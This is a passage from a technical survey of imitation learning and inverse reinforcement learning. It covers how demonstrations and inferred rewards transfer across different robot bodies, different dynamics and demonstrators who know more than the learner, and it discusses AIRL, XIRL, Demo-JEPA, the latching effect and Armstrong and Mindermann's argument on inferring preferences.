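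Viano and colleagues used four grid worlds and a fifth grid with coloured objects. Moves ended in a random cell with a probability of up to 20% for the demonstrator and up to 10% for the learner. The standard method earned less reward as the demonstrator became noisier than the learner. The robust method earned nearly as much as a learner that knew the true reward, though it sometimes did slightly worse than the standard method when the demonstrator had little noise. The main plots show whichever of four values of α performed best, which overstates how well the method would do in practice, since a designer wouldn't know the best value in advance. They suggest setting 1 − α to half the estimated distance between the two sets of dynamics. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of how different the dynamics are, even though the learner doesn't need a model of the demonstrator's dynamics.

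The 2016 learner needs the demonstrator's full dynamics throughout training, which is why Viano and colleagues left it out of their comparison. With those dynamics and sufficiently detailed features, the learner can handle the fork easily. Under the 0–1 loss, it works out that the demonstrator ends up in the good place 95% of the time, so the learner always goes there itself. A company with simulators of two robots can supply both sets of dynamics, but the dynamics of a person's arm are much harder to write down.

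### Leaving out what the learner can't reproduce

Adversarial methods that use a discriminator have the additional problem that it may identify the learner by its body or dynamics alone (Lu and Tompson, 2020, *ADAIL*). If the demonstrator always moves faster than the learner can, the discriminator can tell them apart by speed, and the learner gets no useful signal about anything else.

ADAIL trains the discriminator's internal features to carry as little information about the dynamics as possible. It also trains the policy in many simulated versions of the task, along with a network that estimates the current dynamics. In one test, a cart had to balance a pole, and some versions reversed the direction of the force. GAIL failed on the reversed versions even after training on the full range of versions, while ADAIL did as well on them as on the others. But training the policy requires a simulator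 whose dynamics the designer can vary.

Another approach is to ignore demonstrations that the learner can't reproduce. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, estimate this from the robot's own experience. Their discriminator compares changes of state, since a person's recorded movements don't include robot actions. A second network learns to compress the robot's own changes of state and reconstruct them. It does this well for familiar movements and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error e indicates whether the robot can make a demonstrated movement. The weight of that movement is

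weight = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), limited to between 0 and 1

where the two thresholds τ mark the errors at which the weight reaches 0 and 1. The discriminator multiplies each demonstrated change by its weight, so the learner has little incentive to copy movements with low weights.

Nearly everything is unfamiliar at the start of training, so the thresholds rise gradually as the robot gains experience. One test used slow demonstrations, which the learner could reproduce, and fast ones, which it couldn't. Between rounds 100 and 3,000, the average weight of the slow demonstrations rose from 0.14 to 0.92, while that of the fast ones rose only from 0.02 to 0.14.

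Takebayashi and colleagues compared this method with the same adversarial method without weights, and with a version that learns weights intended to pick out good demonstrations. In the two simplest tests, a point had to cross eight metres without exceeding its speed limit. The demonstrations in one test followed a single path at two speeds. In the other, they followed five paths, two of which the point could reproduce. In the remaining tests, a four-legged robot had to walk to an object and pick it up. It was trained on 30 human demonstrations that deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts.

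| Test | Weighted by reproducibility | Weighted by quality | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, two speeds | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Point, five paths | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Four-legged robot, simulated, random target | 86% | 26% | 35% |
| Four-legged robot, real, 40 trials | 75% | 15% | 15% |

The point tests used 20 random seeds, with ten runs for each. The 20% figure in the two-speed test is doubtful because its standard deviation of 44.7 points is higher than is possible for 20 seeds with that average. One success in five would give exactly that deviation. Even so, the differences are large, and they also appear on the real robot, where the quality-weighted policy often failed to grasp the object. In simulation, that policy tilted the body so steeply that the gripper hit the ground.

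The point tests somewhat favour the method, because a run ended as soon as the point exceeded its speed limit. Takebayashi and colleagues also say that their weights reflect the robot's body and not its surroundings, so a movement possible on a flat floor may still get a high weight on stairs.

Weighting can pick out the demonstrations that the learner is able to reproduce, but it can't convert the others into movements the learner can make. Both point tests included some demonstrations that the learner could reproduce. If every recording showed the demonstrator climbing the barrier, the weights would remove the part of each recording that gets the robot across, and the learner would have no example of another way to the goal.

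### Matching hands, or matching goals

Translating a demonstration from one body to another requires an explicit rule for what corresponds to what. In *CEI*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define one for robot hands. They mark the surfaces that touch objects, such as finger pads, on both the demonstrator's hand and the learner's. For each moment of a demonstration, their method searches for joint angles that put the learner's surfaces in nearly the same positions and orientations as the demonstrator's. It needs an accurate description of both robots' shapes and joints, but no demonstrations by the learner.

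Wu and colleagues translated demonstrations from an arm with a two-finger gripper to 16 other combinations of arm and hand, then replayed them in simulation. Depending on the combination, the simulated robots opened a drawer in 78% to 100% of attempts, picked up a cube in 19% to 88%, and stacked one cube on another in 0% to 57%. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower success rates on the cube tasks to contact. Their translation rule covers the position of the fingers but not the forces, so a cube can slip out of a hand that is in the right place.

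Sometimes copying the demonstrator's hand movements is the wrong aim. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, give the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person can scoop them all up at once, whereas a two-finger gripper may have to move them one by one. Their movements differ at almost every moment, but in both cases the pens end up in the cup.

XIRL learns a reward from videos of several different bodies doing the same task. A network converts each frame into a list of 32 numbers, called an *embedding*. Training picks a frame in one video, finds the closest embedding in a second video, and then finds the closest embedding to that one back in the first. The loss is the squared number of frames by which this round trip misses its starting point. (The actual calculation uses weighted averages of frames, so that the network can learn from small improvements.) Frames at the same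 stage of the task end up with similar embeddings, even if one body took twice as long to get there, and nobody has to label which frames correspond. The reward is then

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, g is the average embedding of the videos' last frames, and κ is a scaling constant. This reward has no clock. Some earlier methods compared the learner at each moment with a reference recording at the same moment, which causes the trouble seen in the corridor.

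Zakka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated sweeping task with four bodies: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper. The longest stick could sweep up all the debris at once, while the gripper took 2.3 times as long on average. For each body, they trained the reward on videos of the other three, then let the body practise with that reward. The body learned faster than it did with three other learned rewards, and in some cases faster than with the true reward, which was given only at the end of a run. They published learning curves but no table of success rates. Rewards trained on videos of people also helped a simulated arm learn to push an object, but they didn't test a real robot.

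*XIRL* is now mainly of historical interest. *Learn what matters* (2022) reported a method that outperformed it on every pairing of bodies tested, although that comparison used exact positions instead of images. XIRL also needs every video to show a success, because the last frames count towards the goal g even when the attempt fails. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) took up this limitation. A further question is whether a learned reward of this kind remains correct under new dynamics.

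A more recent method, *Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), infers a series of goals instead of one. A network takes the learner's current camera image and two frames of the demonstration, and predicts the embedding of what the learner's camera should show a little later, with the learner's own arm in the scene. The learner then uses a model of its own dynamics to search for actions that lead to that embedding. It moves on to the next part of the demonstration only once it is close enough to the current goal, so a slow arm can take as long as it needs.

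He and colleagues trained a Franka arm to follow videos of a different arm, a Sawyer in simulation and a UR5e in the laboratory. They compared their method with VPP, which bases its actions on predictions of future video, and XSkill, which breaks videos into shared skills. The tasks fell into three groups. For familiar tasks, the training data included paired videos of the two arms and recordings of the Franka's actions. For video-only tasks, it included only the paired videos. New tasks weren't in the training data.

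| Success rate | Familiar tasks | Video-only tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo-JEPA, simulated | 31% | 45% | 36% |
| VPP, simulated | 47% | 28% | 4% |
| XSkill, simulated | 39% | 17% | 3% |
| Demo-JEPA, real | 43% | 55% | 25% |
| VPP, real | 65% | 53% | 0% |
| XSkill, real | 45% | 40% | 5% |

Demo-JEPA did the worst of the three on familiar tasks and by far the best on new ones, though on the real arm it succeeded in only ten of 40 attempts (25%). When He and colleagues skipped the translation step and used the demonstrator's future embeddings directly as goals, the learner failed on every task, so the step is essential. It also works fairly well, since ideal goals, taken from recordings of the Franka itself, raised success on new simulated tasks only from 36% to 42%. Most of the remaining failures therefore seem to come from the learner's planning or its model of its own dynamics.

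However, the training data supplied much of the correspondence. In simulation, He and colleagues made the paired videos by having one arm replay the path of the other's gripper. For the real arms, they used software that aligned separate recordings by how far the task had progressed. Two robot arms working at a table are also much more alike than a robot and a person, so these results don't show how well the method would work on videos of people.

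### Demonstrators who know more

The learner may also lack the demonstrator's knowledge. For example, a commuter might leave the motorway early after hearing traffic news on the radio. A learner without a radio would see the commuter sometimes take the early exit for no apparent reason.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) show in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that cloning can fail even when the learner could find out what it needs to know. In their simplest example, one of five levers is chosen at random to be the correct one for each run. The demonstrator knows which it is and nearly always pulls it. After each pull, a light indicates whether the lever was correct, but it is sometimes wrong. The learner trains on recordings of the pulls and lights, then has to choose levers without being told which is correct.

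In the recordings, a pull is strong evidence about the correct lever, because the demonstrator knew. A clone learns to rely on this. When it plays, its own first pull is a guess, but it treats the guess as though the demonstrator had made it. Suppose the demonstrator is right 99% of the time and the light 60% of the time, and that the light signals "wrong" after the learner's first pull. These are the probabilities that the lever it pulled is correct:

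| | Before the pull | After the "wrong" signal |
|---|---|---|
| The clone's estimate | 20% | 98.5% |
| The correct estimate | 20% | 14.3% |

The clone pulls the same lever again, treats that pull as further confirmation, and keeps pulling it. Swamy and colleagues call this the *latching effect*. In the runs where it occurred, the clone was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 pulls. They cite earlier reports of cloned driving policies that kept steering or braking simply because they had just done so.

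A more reliable demonstrator makes the problem worse. If the demonstrator is right 99% of the time, each repeated pull looks like such strong evidence that the light has to be right about 99.8% of the time to outweigh it. If the demonstrator is right only 80% of the time, the light only has to be right about 95.5% of the time. Swamy and colleagues found the same kind of sharp boundary in their simulations, where a slight change in either error rate could determine whether the clone recovered.

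A learner that practises under its own control doesn't have this problem, because its training includes the consequences of its own guesses. Swamy and colleagues proved that such a learner can eventually match the demonstrator's reward per step if its observations reveal the missing information in time and its early mistakes are recoverable. The result covers both DAgger, which queries the demonstrator, and methods that match rewards in a simulator. By contrast, a clone's early mistakes can permanently lower its average reward.

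Two other experiments used simulated running robots. In one, the demonstrator knew the target speed, while the learner could observe only whether it was running faster or slower than the target. In the other, the learner found out the target after 200 steps. Giving the clone a record of the last five steps should have helped it work out the target, but it earned less reward on average than without the record. DAgger showed no such sharp decline. Each method had only four training runs, but the result agrees with the theory.

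The argument also applies to a language model that learns from writers who have information it lacks. Suppose the writers always state a person's birthplace, and the model can only narrow it down to 20 equally likely towns. Log loss is lowest if the model names each town 5% of the time. It never outputs "I don't know", because the writers never wrote that. This matches the writers' behaviour as closely as the model's information allows, but the town is wrong 95% of the time. The latching effect can then occur, because the model continues the answer as if an informed writer had chosen the town. Pedro Ortega and colleagues, who devised the lever problem in 2021, called this "self-delusion".

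Practice with a better-informed teacher doesn't necessarily solve the birthplace problem. Suppose a stronger model that can name the right town scores each of the learner's answers by how likely it would be to give that answer itself. "I don't know" then scores badly too, because the stronger model is unlikely to say it. The designer could instead give a reward of 1 for the right town, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A guess would earn −0.9 on average, so the learner would do better to say that it doesn't know.

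## Whether an inferred reward carries over to different dynamics

The usual argument for inferring rewards instead of copying actions is that a reward still applies when the dynamics change, as they did when the commuter's bridge reopened. The argument extends to embodiment, since a learner with a different body has different dynamics. But the learner that drove across the bridge did so because it had found the right explanation for the commuter's route. If it had settled on the bakery as the explanation, it would have kept driving through the town, as the clone did.

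*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines an inferred reward as *transferable* to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, the best policy for the inferred reward earns within ε of the maximum true reward. An inferred reward can fail to meet this condition even if it explains every recording.

### How harmless shaping becomes harmful

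Potential shaping adds reward when an agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, as long as the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Many methods instead learn a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Shaping such a reward builds in a prediction of the next state, which is wrong once the dynamics change.

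Fu and colleagues show this with three states. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two buttons. Button a takes it to room A and button b takes it to room B, and from either room it returns to the hall on the next step. The true reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the robot should always press a. A reward of 1 for pressing a, −1 for pressing b and 0 for the return trips fits this behaviour equally well. This second reward is the true reward after shaping with a potential of 1 in room A and −1 in room B.

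Now an electrician swaps the wires, so button a leads to room B. A learner with the shaped reward still presses a and loses 1 on every round trip. Its reward only records which button the demonstrator pressed, so the learner does no better than a clone.

### When nobody can guarantee transfer

When rewards depend on the next state, demonstrations under one set of dynamics can fit two rewards that favor different behavior under another. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor on which a robot trying to move right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for landing on any of these cells. Another gives −3 for the cell directly to the right and 3 for each of the other two. Both average 1, so demonstrations on the slippery floor can't show which reward is correct. On a dry floor the robot always lands directly to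 the right, so the first reward favors moving right and the second discourages it.

Even a tiny change in the dynamics can prevent an inferred reward from carrying over. If an action leads left or right with equal probability, we can add 1,000 to the reward for ending up on the left and subtract 1,000 on the right without changing the action's expected reward. If the left then becomes 51% likely, the expected reward rises by 20, which may outweigh everything else in the task.

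Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, that the demonstrator follows one of the standard models of choice, and that the reward can depend on the next state and be of any size. Then, for any change in the dynamics, however small, two rewards that both explain the demonstrator's policy can rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders under the new dynamics.

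They prove the same for a change in the discount factor γ, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes. Suppose we raise the reward for the first step of a route by 90 and lower the reward for the second by 100. With γ = 0.9 the changes cancel, but with γ = 0.95 they lower the route's total discounted reward by 5.

These are worst-case results over all possible rewards, so they don't show that transfer usually fails. A method that favors small rewards wouldn't infer a hidden bonus of 1,000. Skalse and Abate add that transfer may still succeed with high probability if the true reward is probably simple and the method favors simple rewards. Their theorem about changed dynamics also doesn't cover rewards that depend only on the state and action. But the robot in the hall had such a reward and still went to the wrong room.

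### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues proposed a stronger restriction in their method AIRL, which appeared at a conference in 2018. Like GAIL, it trains a policy against a discriminator, but the discriminator has a particular form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here D is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator. The function g is the inferred reward, which depends only on the current state, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and meet a further condition, and the true reward also depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward plus a constant. The designer can then discard h and train a new policy on g under different dynamics.

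The restriction works because a reward on states can't directly favour one action over another. Under it, shaping must add the same amount to every action in a state, so all the next states the agent can choose between must have the same potential. In the hall, rooms A and B must have equal potentials, which rules out the misleading reward for pressing a.

Fu and colleagues also require that the dynamics link all states, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The hall example doesn't meet this condition, because the robot can never choose between being in the hall and being in a room. A learner could add 5 to the reward for the hall and subtract 5 from the reward for each room without changing the best behaviour. With this altered reward, the robot would stay in the hall forever if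 new dynamics allowed it to wait there. Recordings of a demonstrator who could have waited in the hall, but didn't, would have ruled this reward out.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the gap in the wall moved from the left to the right after the demonstrations. In the other, a four-legged robot learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. These are the average scores from five runs under the new dynamics:

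| What the learner used | Maze | Disabled robot |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward on states only | −8.8 | 130 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41 |
| Policy trained with GAIL | −29.9 | −59 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 316 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With a state-only reward, the disabled robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait no demonstration had shown, though it scored well under half of what it could with the true reward. The reward on states and actions did about as badly as the copied policy, so inferring a reward helped only when Fu and colleagues restricted it to depend on states alone.

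Restricting the learned reward to the state hurts performance when the true reward depends on more than the state. On an ordinary imitation task with a simulated runner, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could also use actions.

The theory also has a gap, because Fu and colleagues state their transfer theorem for dynamics in general, but their proof works only if the dynamics are deterministic. On a roulette wheel, for example, the next state is random whatever the agent does. All the states are linked, but we can't infer anything about the reward from the agent's behaviour.

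Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that several later studies got poor transfer from AIRL, and that some researchers blamed the linking condition. They replace that condition with a test on P, the matrix of the demonstrator's transition probabilities between states. The rank of P − I, where I is the identity matrix, must be one less than the number of states. They prove that large random matrices almost always pass. But the roulette wheel also passes, because the test depends only on where the demonstrator goes, not on what its other actions would have done. Their practical advice may be more useful. They attribute the poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm, and report better results from using an algorithm that learns only from fresh data to infer the reward and one that reuses old data to train the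 new policy.

### Demonstrations under two sets of dynamics

One can also watch demonstrators pursue the same reward under different dynamics. If the wires are swapped, a second demonstrator in the hall presses b, which the reward for pressing a can't explain. Likewise, watching the commuter on one morning with the bridge open would reveal more about their interest in the bakery than watching on ten more mornings with it shut.

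Paul Rolland and colleagues worked out in 2022 when two sets of dynamics are enough, assuming that the learner knows both demonstrators' policies exactly and that these follow the maximum causal entropy model. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present it, the condition is

rank [ E − γP⁰, E − γP¹ ] = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The matrix P⁰ contains the probabilities of each next state under the first dynamics, with a row for every state and action, and P¹ does the same for the second. E just marks which state each row belongs to. The columns of E − γP⁰ generate all the reward changes that shaping can hide under the first dynamics. Each matrix has |S| columns, so together they have 2|S|. The rank is always at least one lower than this, because adding the same constant to every reward goes unnoticed under both dynamics. If nothing else lowers the rank, a constant is all that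 remains hidden, and it doesn't affect the best policy under any dynamics.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found that this test can be badly misleading when the learner has only recordings. Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and each run starts in either state with equal probability.

- **First dynamics:** the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.
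- **Second dynamics:** the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this by a small amount β.

Suppose the learner infers the negative of the true reward, −1 in state 1. Under the first dynamics, the actions make no difference, so the demonstrator picks them at random, which the negated reward explains perfectly. Under the second, with β = 0.1, the demonstrator chooses action 1 in state 0 about 52% of the time, while an agent with the negated reward would choose it about 48% of the time. The demonstrator's policy then falls only about 0.013 short of the best possible total under the negated reward.

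The rank condition holds for any β above zero, so with perfect knowledge the learner would reject the negated reward. With recordings, it would need roughly 1,800 choices in state 0 to be fairly sure which way the preference goes, or about 200,000 if β were 0.01. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state wouldn't help, since the true reward and its negation both already do.

The new dynamics let the agent choose. In state 0, action 0 keeps it there and action 1 takes it to state 1 for good. An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with a probability of 79% at each step. The learner stays there 96% of the time. Its total, counting the bonus for randomness, is 4.81 below the best possible total of about 16.2. (The formula printed in the paper describes slightly different dynamics, for which the loss would be about 1.1. The figure of 4.81 matches the dynamics described here.)

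### Angles instead of ranks

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much the reward changes that demonstrations can't reveal differ between two sets of dynamics. In the two-state example, a reward consists of four numbers, one for each state and action. Ignoring constants leaves three dimensions, and the changes that shaping can make without affecting optimal behavior under one set of dynamics form a line through this space. Nearly optimal demonstrations place the true reward in a narrow tube around a line in that direction. A second set of dynamics gives a second tube. The overlap is small if the tubes cross at a wide angle, but if they are almost parallel, it is long and can include very different rewards.

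With more states, the lines become higher-dimensional spaces, and *principal angles* measure how they are oriented relative to each other. The first principal angle is always zero because of the shared constant. The second, θ, determines how well the recordings pin down the reward. If each set of demonstrations fixes the reward to within a distance d in the directions it reveals, both together fix it to within d / sin(θ/2), apart from a constant. The bound on the transfer loss grows with the square of this:

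| Angle θ | Largest reward error, as a multiple of d | Factor in the bound on transfer loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10° | 11 | 132 |
| 1° | 115 | 13,131 |

The rank condition only requires θ to be above zero, so an angle of 1° satisfies it just as 90° does. Two very different sets of dynamics can also have an angle of zero between them. For example, dynamics that move the agent to state 0 with probability 0.75 regardless of the action leave exactly the same rewards indistinguishable as dynamics that move it there with probability 0.25.

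Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward inferred from a single demonstrator transfers approximately to new dynamics if the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, even the smallest change could be disastrous. The results differ because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use rewards on states and actions and limit the size of those rewards, which excludes the hidden bonus of 1,000.

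Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees are too loose to be useful as numerical bounds. For the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the constant that multiplies the demonstrators' remaining error is above 10¹⁸ before the angle increases it further. They acknowledge that the constants are large and don't know whether they can be improved. In their experiment, two demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a wind blowing north and the other in a wind blowing east. Stronger winds made the angle larger and, as the theory predicts, the inferred reward then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions switched round.

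### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A designer who can change the dynamics can choose those under which demonstrations reveal the most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for doing this. It is intended for laboratories where changing an object's weight or friction is easy but having a skilled person demonstrate the task again is expensive.

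The learner has a fixed list of available dynamics and requests demonstrations under one of them at a time. It warms up by going through the list in turn. For each set of dynamics, it then calculates how strongly the best policy would respond to changes in the reward, and compares this with what earlier demonstrations have shown. It requests the next demonstration under the dynamics where it has the most left to learn, and updates its estimate of the reward.

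Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the largest transfer loss over the list shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. The error in the reward shrinks only as 1/√n, but near the best policy the loss depends on the square of that error. The rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are on the list. For dynamics outside the list, there may be an additional loss that more demonstrations can't remove, because some parts of the reward don't affect behaviour under any of the available dynamics.

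One experiment used 100 mazes with the same three goals but different walls. When the learner actively chose the mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the transfer loss that it reached with 100 when going through the mazes in turn. This version of the active learner had no warm-up, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often picked mazes whose goals were unreachable. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally good.

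Another experiment used lists of ten randomly generated dynamics and tested each method on 1,000 new dynamics after 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the even lists, all pairs of dynamics were about equally different, while in the uneven lists some pairs were much more alike than others.

| Method | Dynamics in the demonstrations | Even lists | Uneven lists |
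|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | Chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | Chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Inferred reward | Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inferred reward | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |

When the demonstrations covered only one set of dynamics, cloning transferred better than inferring a reward. On the even lists, a robust imitation method trained on demonstrations under several dynamics also did much better than a reward inferred from demonstrations under one. Much of the benefit that people attribute to explaining demonstrations therefore seems to come from having demonstrations under varied dynamics. Inferring a reward made the best use of that variety, and active choice helped most when the list was uneven.

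All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated agents that followed the maximum causal entropy model, and the learner knew how random they were. Villin and colleagues prove that a mistaken model of the demonstrator adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is under that model. They haven't tested the method on people or on problems too large for exact calculation.

### Acting when several rewards still fit

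Sometimes no further demonstrations are available and the learner has to act on an ambiguous reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, group existing methods by whether they plan for the best case, the worst case or the average over the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

Suppose the bridge reopens and a new ferry starts running. The learner has to choose a route on the commuter's behalf. The bridge takes 20 minutes, the ferry 28 and the town 35. One explanation of the ten mornings is that the commuter only cares about time. Another is that the commuter is also afraid of crossing water, and would accept a delay of 25 minutes to avoid the bridge or 12 to avoid the ferry. The table shows how many minutes' worth of reward each choice loses compared with the best choice under each explanation:

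| Route | Cares only about time | Afraid of crossing | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Ferry | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Town | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

A best-case method follows any reward that fits the demonstrations, so it chooses the bridge or the town depending on which reward it finds. Lazzati and Metelli call this approach overly optimistic and point to experiments in which such methods transferred badly. A worst-case method takes the ferry, the only route whose loss is never more than 8. If the rewards that fit are equally likely, the method that minimises the average loss takes the bridge.

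Worst-case methods need a limit on the size of the reward, because otherwise the possible loss is infinite. The choice of limit affects the answer, and the optimisation is generally hard to compute. Averaging is easier because, for a given policy, the total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. In the example, the average commuter would accept a delay of 12.5 minutes to avoid the bridge and 6 to avoid the ferry. With these delays included, the routes come to 32.5, 34 and 35 minutes, and the bridge is again the best.

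The average depends on how likely each reward is. If fear is three times as likely as a pure interest in time, the town becomes the best choice. Lazzati and Metelli show that even treating all rewards within some range as equally likely favours some policies over others. Suppose one door leads to a room with one activity and another leads to a room with ten. If each activity's reward is drawn at random from the same range, the best activity is behind the second door ten times out of eleven. Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner therefore assigns a higher probability to demonstrators choosing the second door.

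Lazzati and Metelli therefore weight rewards so that every deterministic policy is equally likely in advance, and derive a formula for the average of the rewards that fit. The learner needs to plan only once, for this average. Treating all policies as equally likely is also questionable, since few people would expect a commuter to be as likely to drive in circles as to go to work.

### Pessimism about rewards and pessimism about behaviour

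The worst-case method that chose the ferry assumes the least favourable reward, whereas the learner in Chen and colleagues' game assumes the least favourable behaviour and minimises its own loss.

Suppose the learner has to take the same route as the commuter and loses 1 if it doesn't. A commuter who cares only about time takes the bridge, and one who is afraid of crossing takes the town road. If the adversary can choose between these two commuters, the learner should pick the bridge or the town road with equal probability, for an expected loss of 0.5. The ferry would lose 1 for certain because neither commuter takes it, even though it is the safest choice for someone deciding on the commuter's behalf.

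The game also avoids the transfer problem when only the learner's body is different. Each player has its own dynamics, so nobody has to apply an inferred reward to a new body.

This no longer works if the demonstrator's dynamics change as well. The ten recorded journeys took 35 minutes each, and an adversary that has to match this average can't represent a commuter who now crosses the bridge in 20 minutes. The designer then has to treat the weights from the old game as a reward and apply them to the new dynamics. This worked on Bashiri and colleagues' simulated highways, but neither of Chen and colleagues' theorems guarantees that the weights will transfer.

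## When the learner can do better than the demonstrator

While the bridge was shut, the commuter took a 35-minute route through the town. Suppose a side street the commuter never noticed would have cut the journey to 32 minutes. A clone wastes the same three minutes every morning. So does a Fisher consistent learner whose loss counts the mornings on which its route differs from the commuter's, because minimising that loss means repeating the commuter's mistake.

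A learner that infers a reward of −1 per minute can beat the commuter by planning a better route. But it won't infer that reward if it assumes the commuter's route is optimal. A 35-minute route isn't optimal for someone who cares only about time, so the learner infers that the commuter dislikes the side street by the equivalent of at least three minutes, and the learner avoids it too. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help much. With a reward of −1 per minute, the maximum entropy model makes the side street e³, or about 20, times as likely as the longer route. The chance of the commuter taking the longer route ten times in a row is then less than one in ten trillion, so a dislike of the side street still explains the choices better.

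To do better than the commuter, the learner needs information that the longer route was a mistake and not a preference, which the ten recordings can't provide because they look the same either way.

### Inferring goals from unlimited data

Christiano argues that this difficulty would remain even with perfect data. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes every practical obstacle, but he says it is still wide open.

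A perfectly accurate model of the person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther", whereas in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. To do better than the person, the learner needs a model of the person's errors so that it can work out which parts of the behaviour to discard. Existing error models mostly add random noise to good decisions, but real human errors are systematic. Christiano doubts that describing these errors is any easier than describing human behaviour in full. It may not even be clear what a person without errors would do.

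He concedes that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. There is also some evidence that an imperfect error model can be useful. Skalse and Abate describe a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. To benefit from this, someone has to be able to tell which model of the demonstrator is more accurate.

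### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

One might hope that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour would also be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it needn't be. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. A pair explains the behaviour if p(R) equals the observed policy. These pairs all explain the commuter equally well:

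| Planner | Reward | What a learner with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well but overlooks the side street | −1 per minute | Take the side street |
| Drives the recorded route whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each recorded action | Repeat the recorded route |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each recorded action | Avoid the recorded actions |
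| Does what the planner in the top row would do for the opposite reward | +1 per minute | Take as long as possible |

Demonstrations under varied dynamics can narrow down the reward when we know how the demonstrator plans. They don't help here, because each candidate pair of planner and reward can match the person's behaviour under any dynamics. If we know nothing about the planner, every reward fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner then chooses, its loss under some reward is at least half the maximum possible.

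They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A few short operations, such as running the planner on the reward or negating both, turn the right pair into each of the misleading ones. If these operations add at most c bits in the chosen programming language, each misleading pair is at most c bits longer than the right one. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, the right pair is at most 2ᶜ times as likely as any misleading one, or about 1,000 times for c = 10. Further recordings can't change these odds, since all the pairs make the same predictions.

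Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is much longer than the misleading ones, in which case simplicity would count against it. The right pair would have to include the exact strength of every bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational.

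The conjecture is open to a serious objection. The misleading pairs are built from the policy, which some program has to generate. If people pursue aims with a particular set of biases, the shortest such program might be the right pair, even if it is long. The misleading pairs would then be slightly longer, and simplicity would favour the right one. An argument like the one for the conjecture would also seem to show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, because a "law" that lists everything that happens fits all the data.

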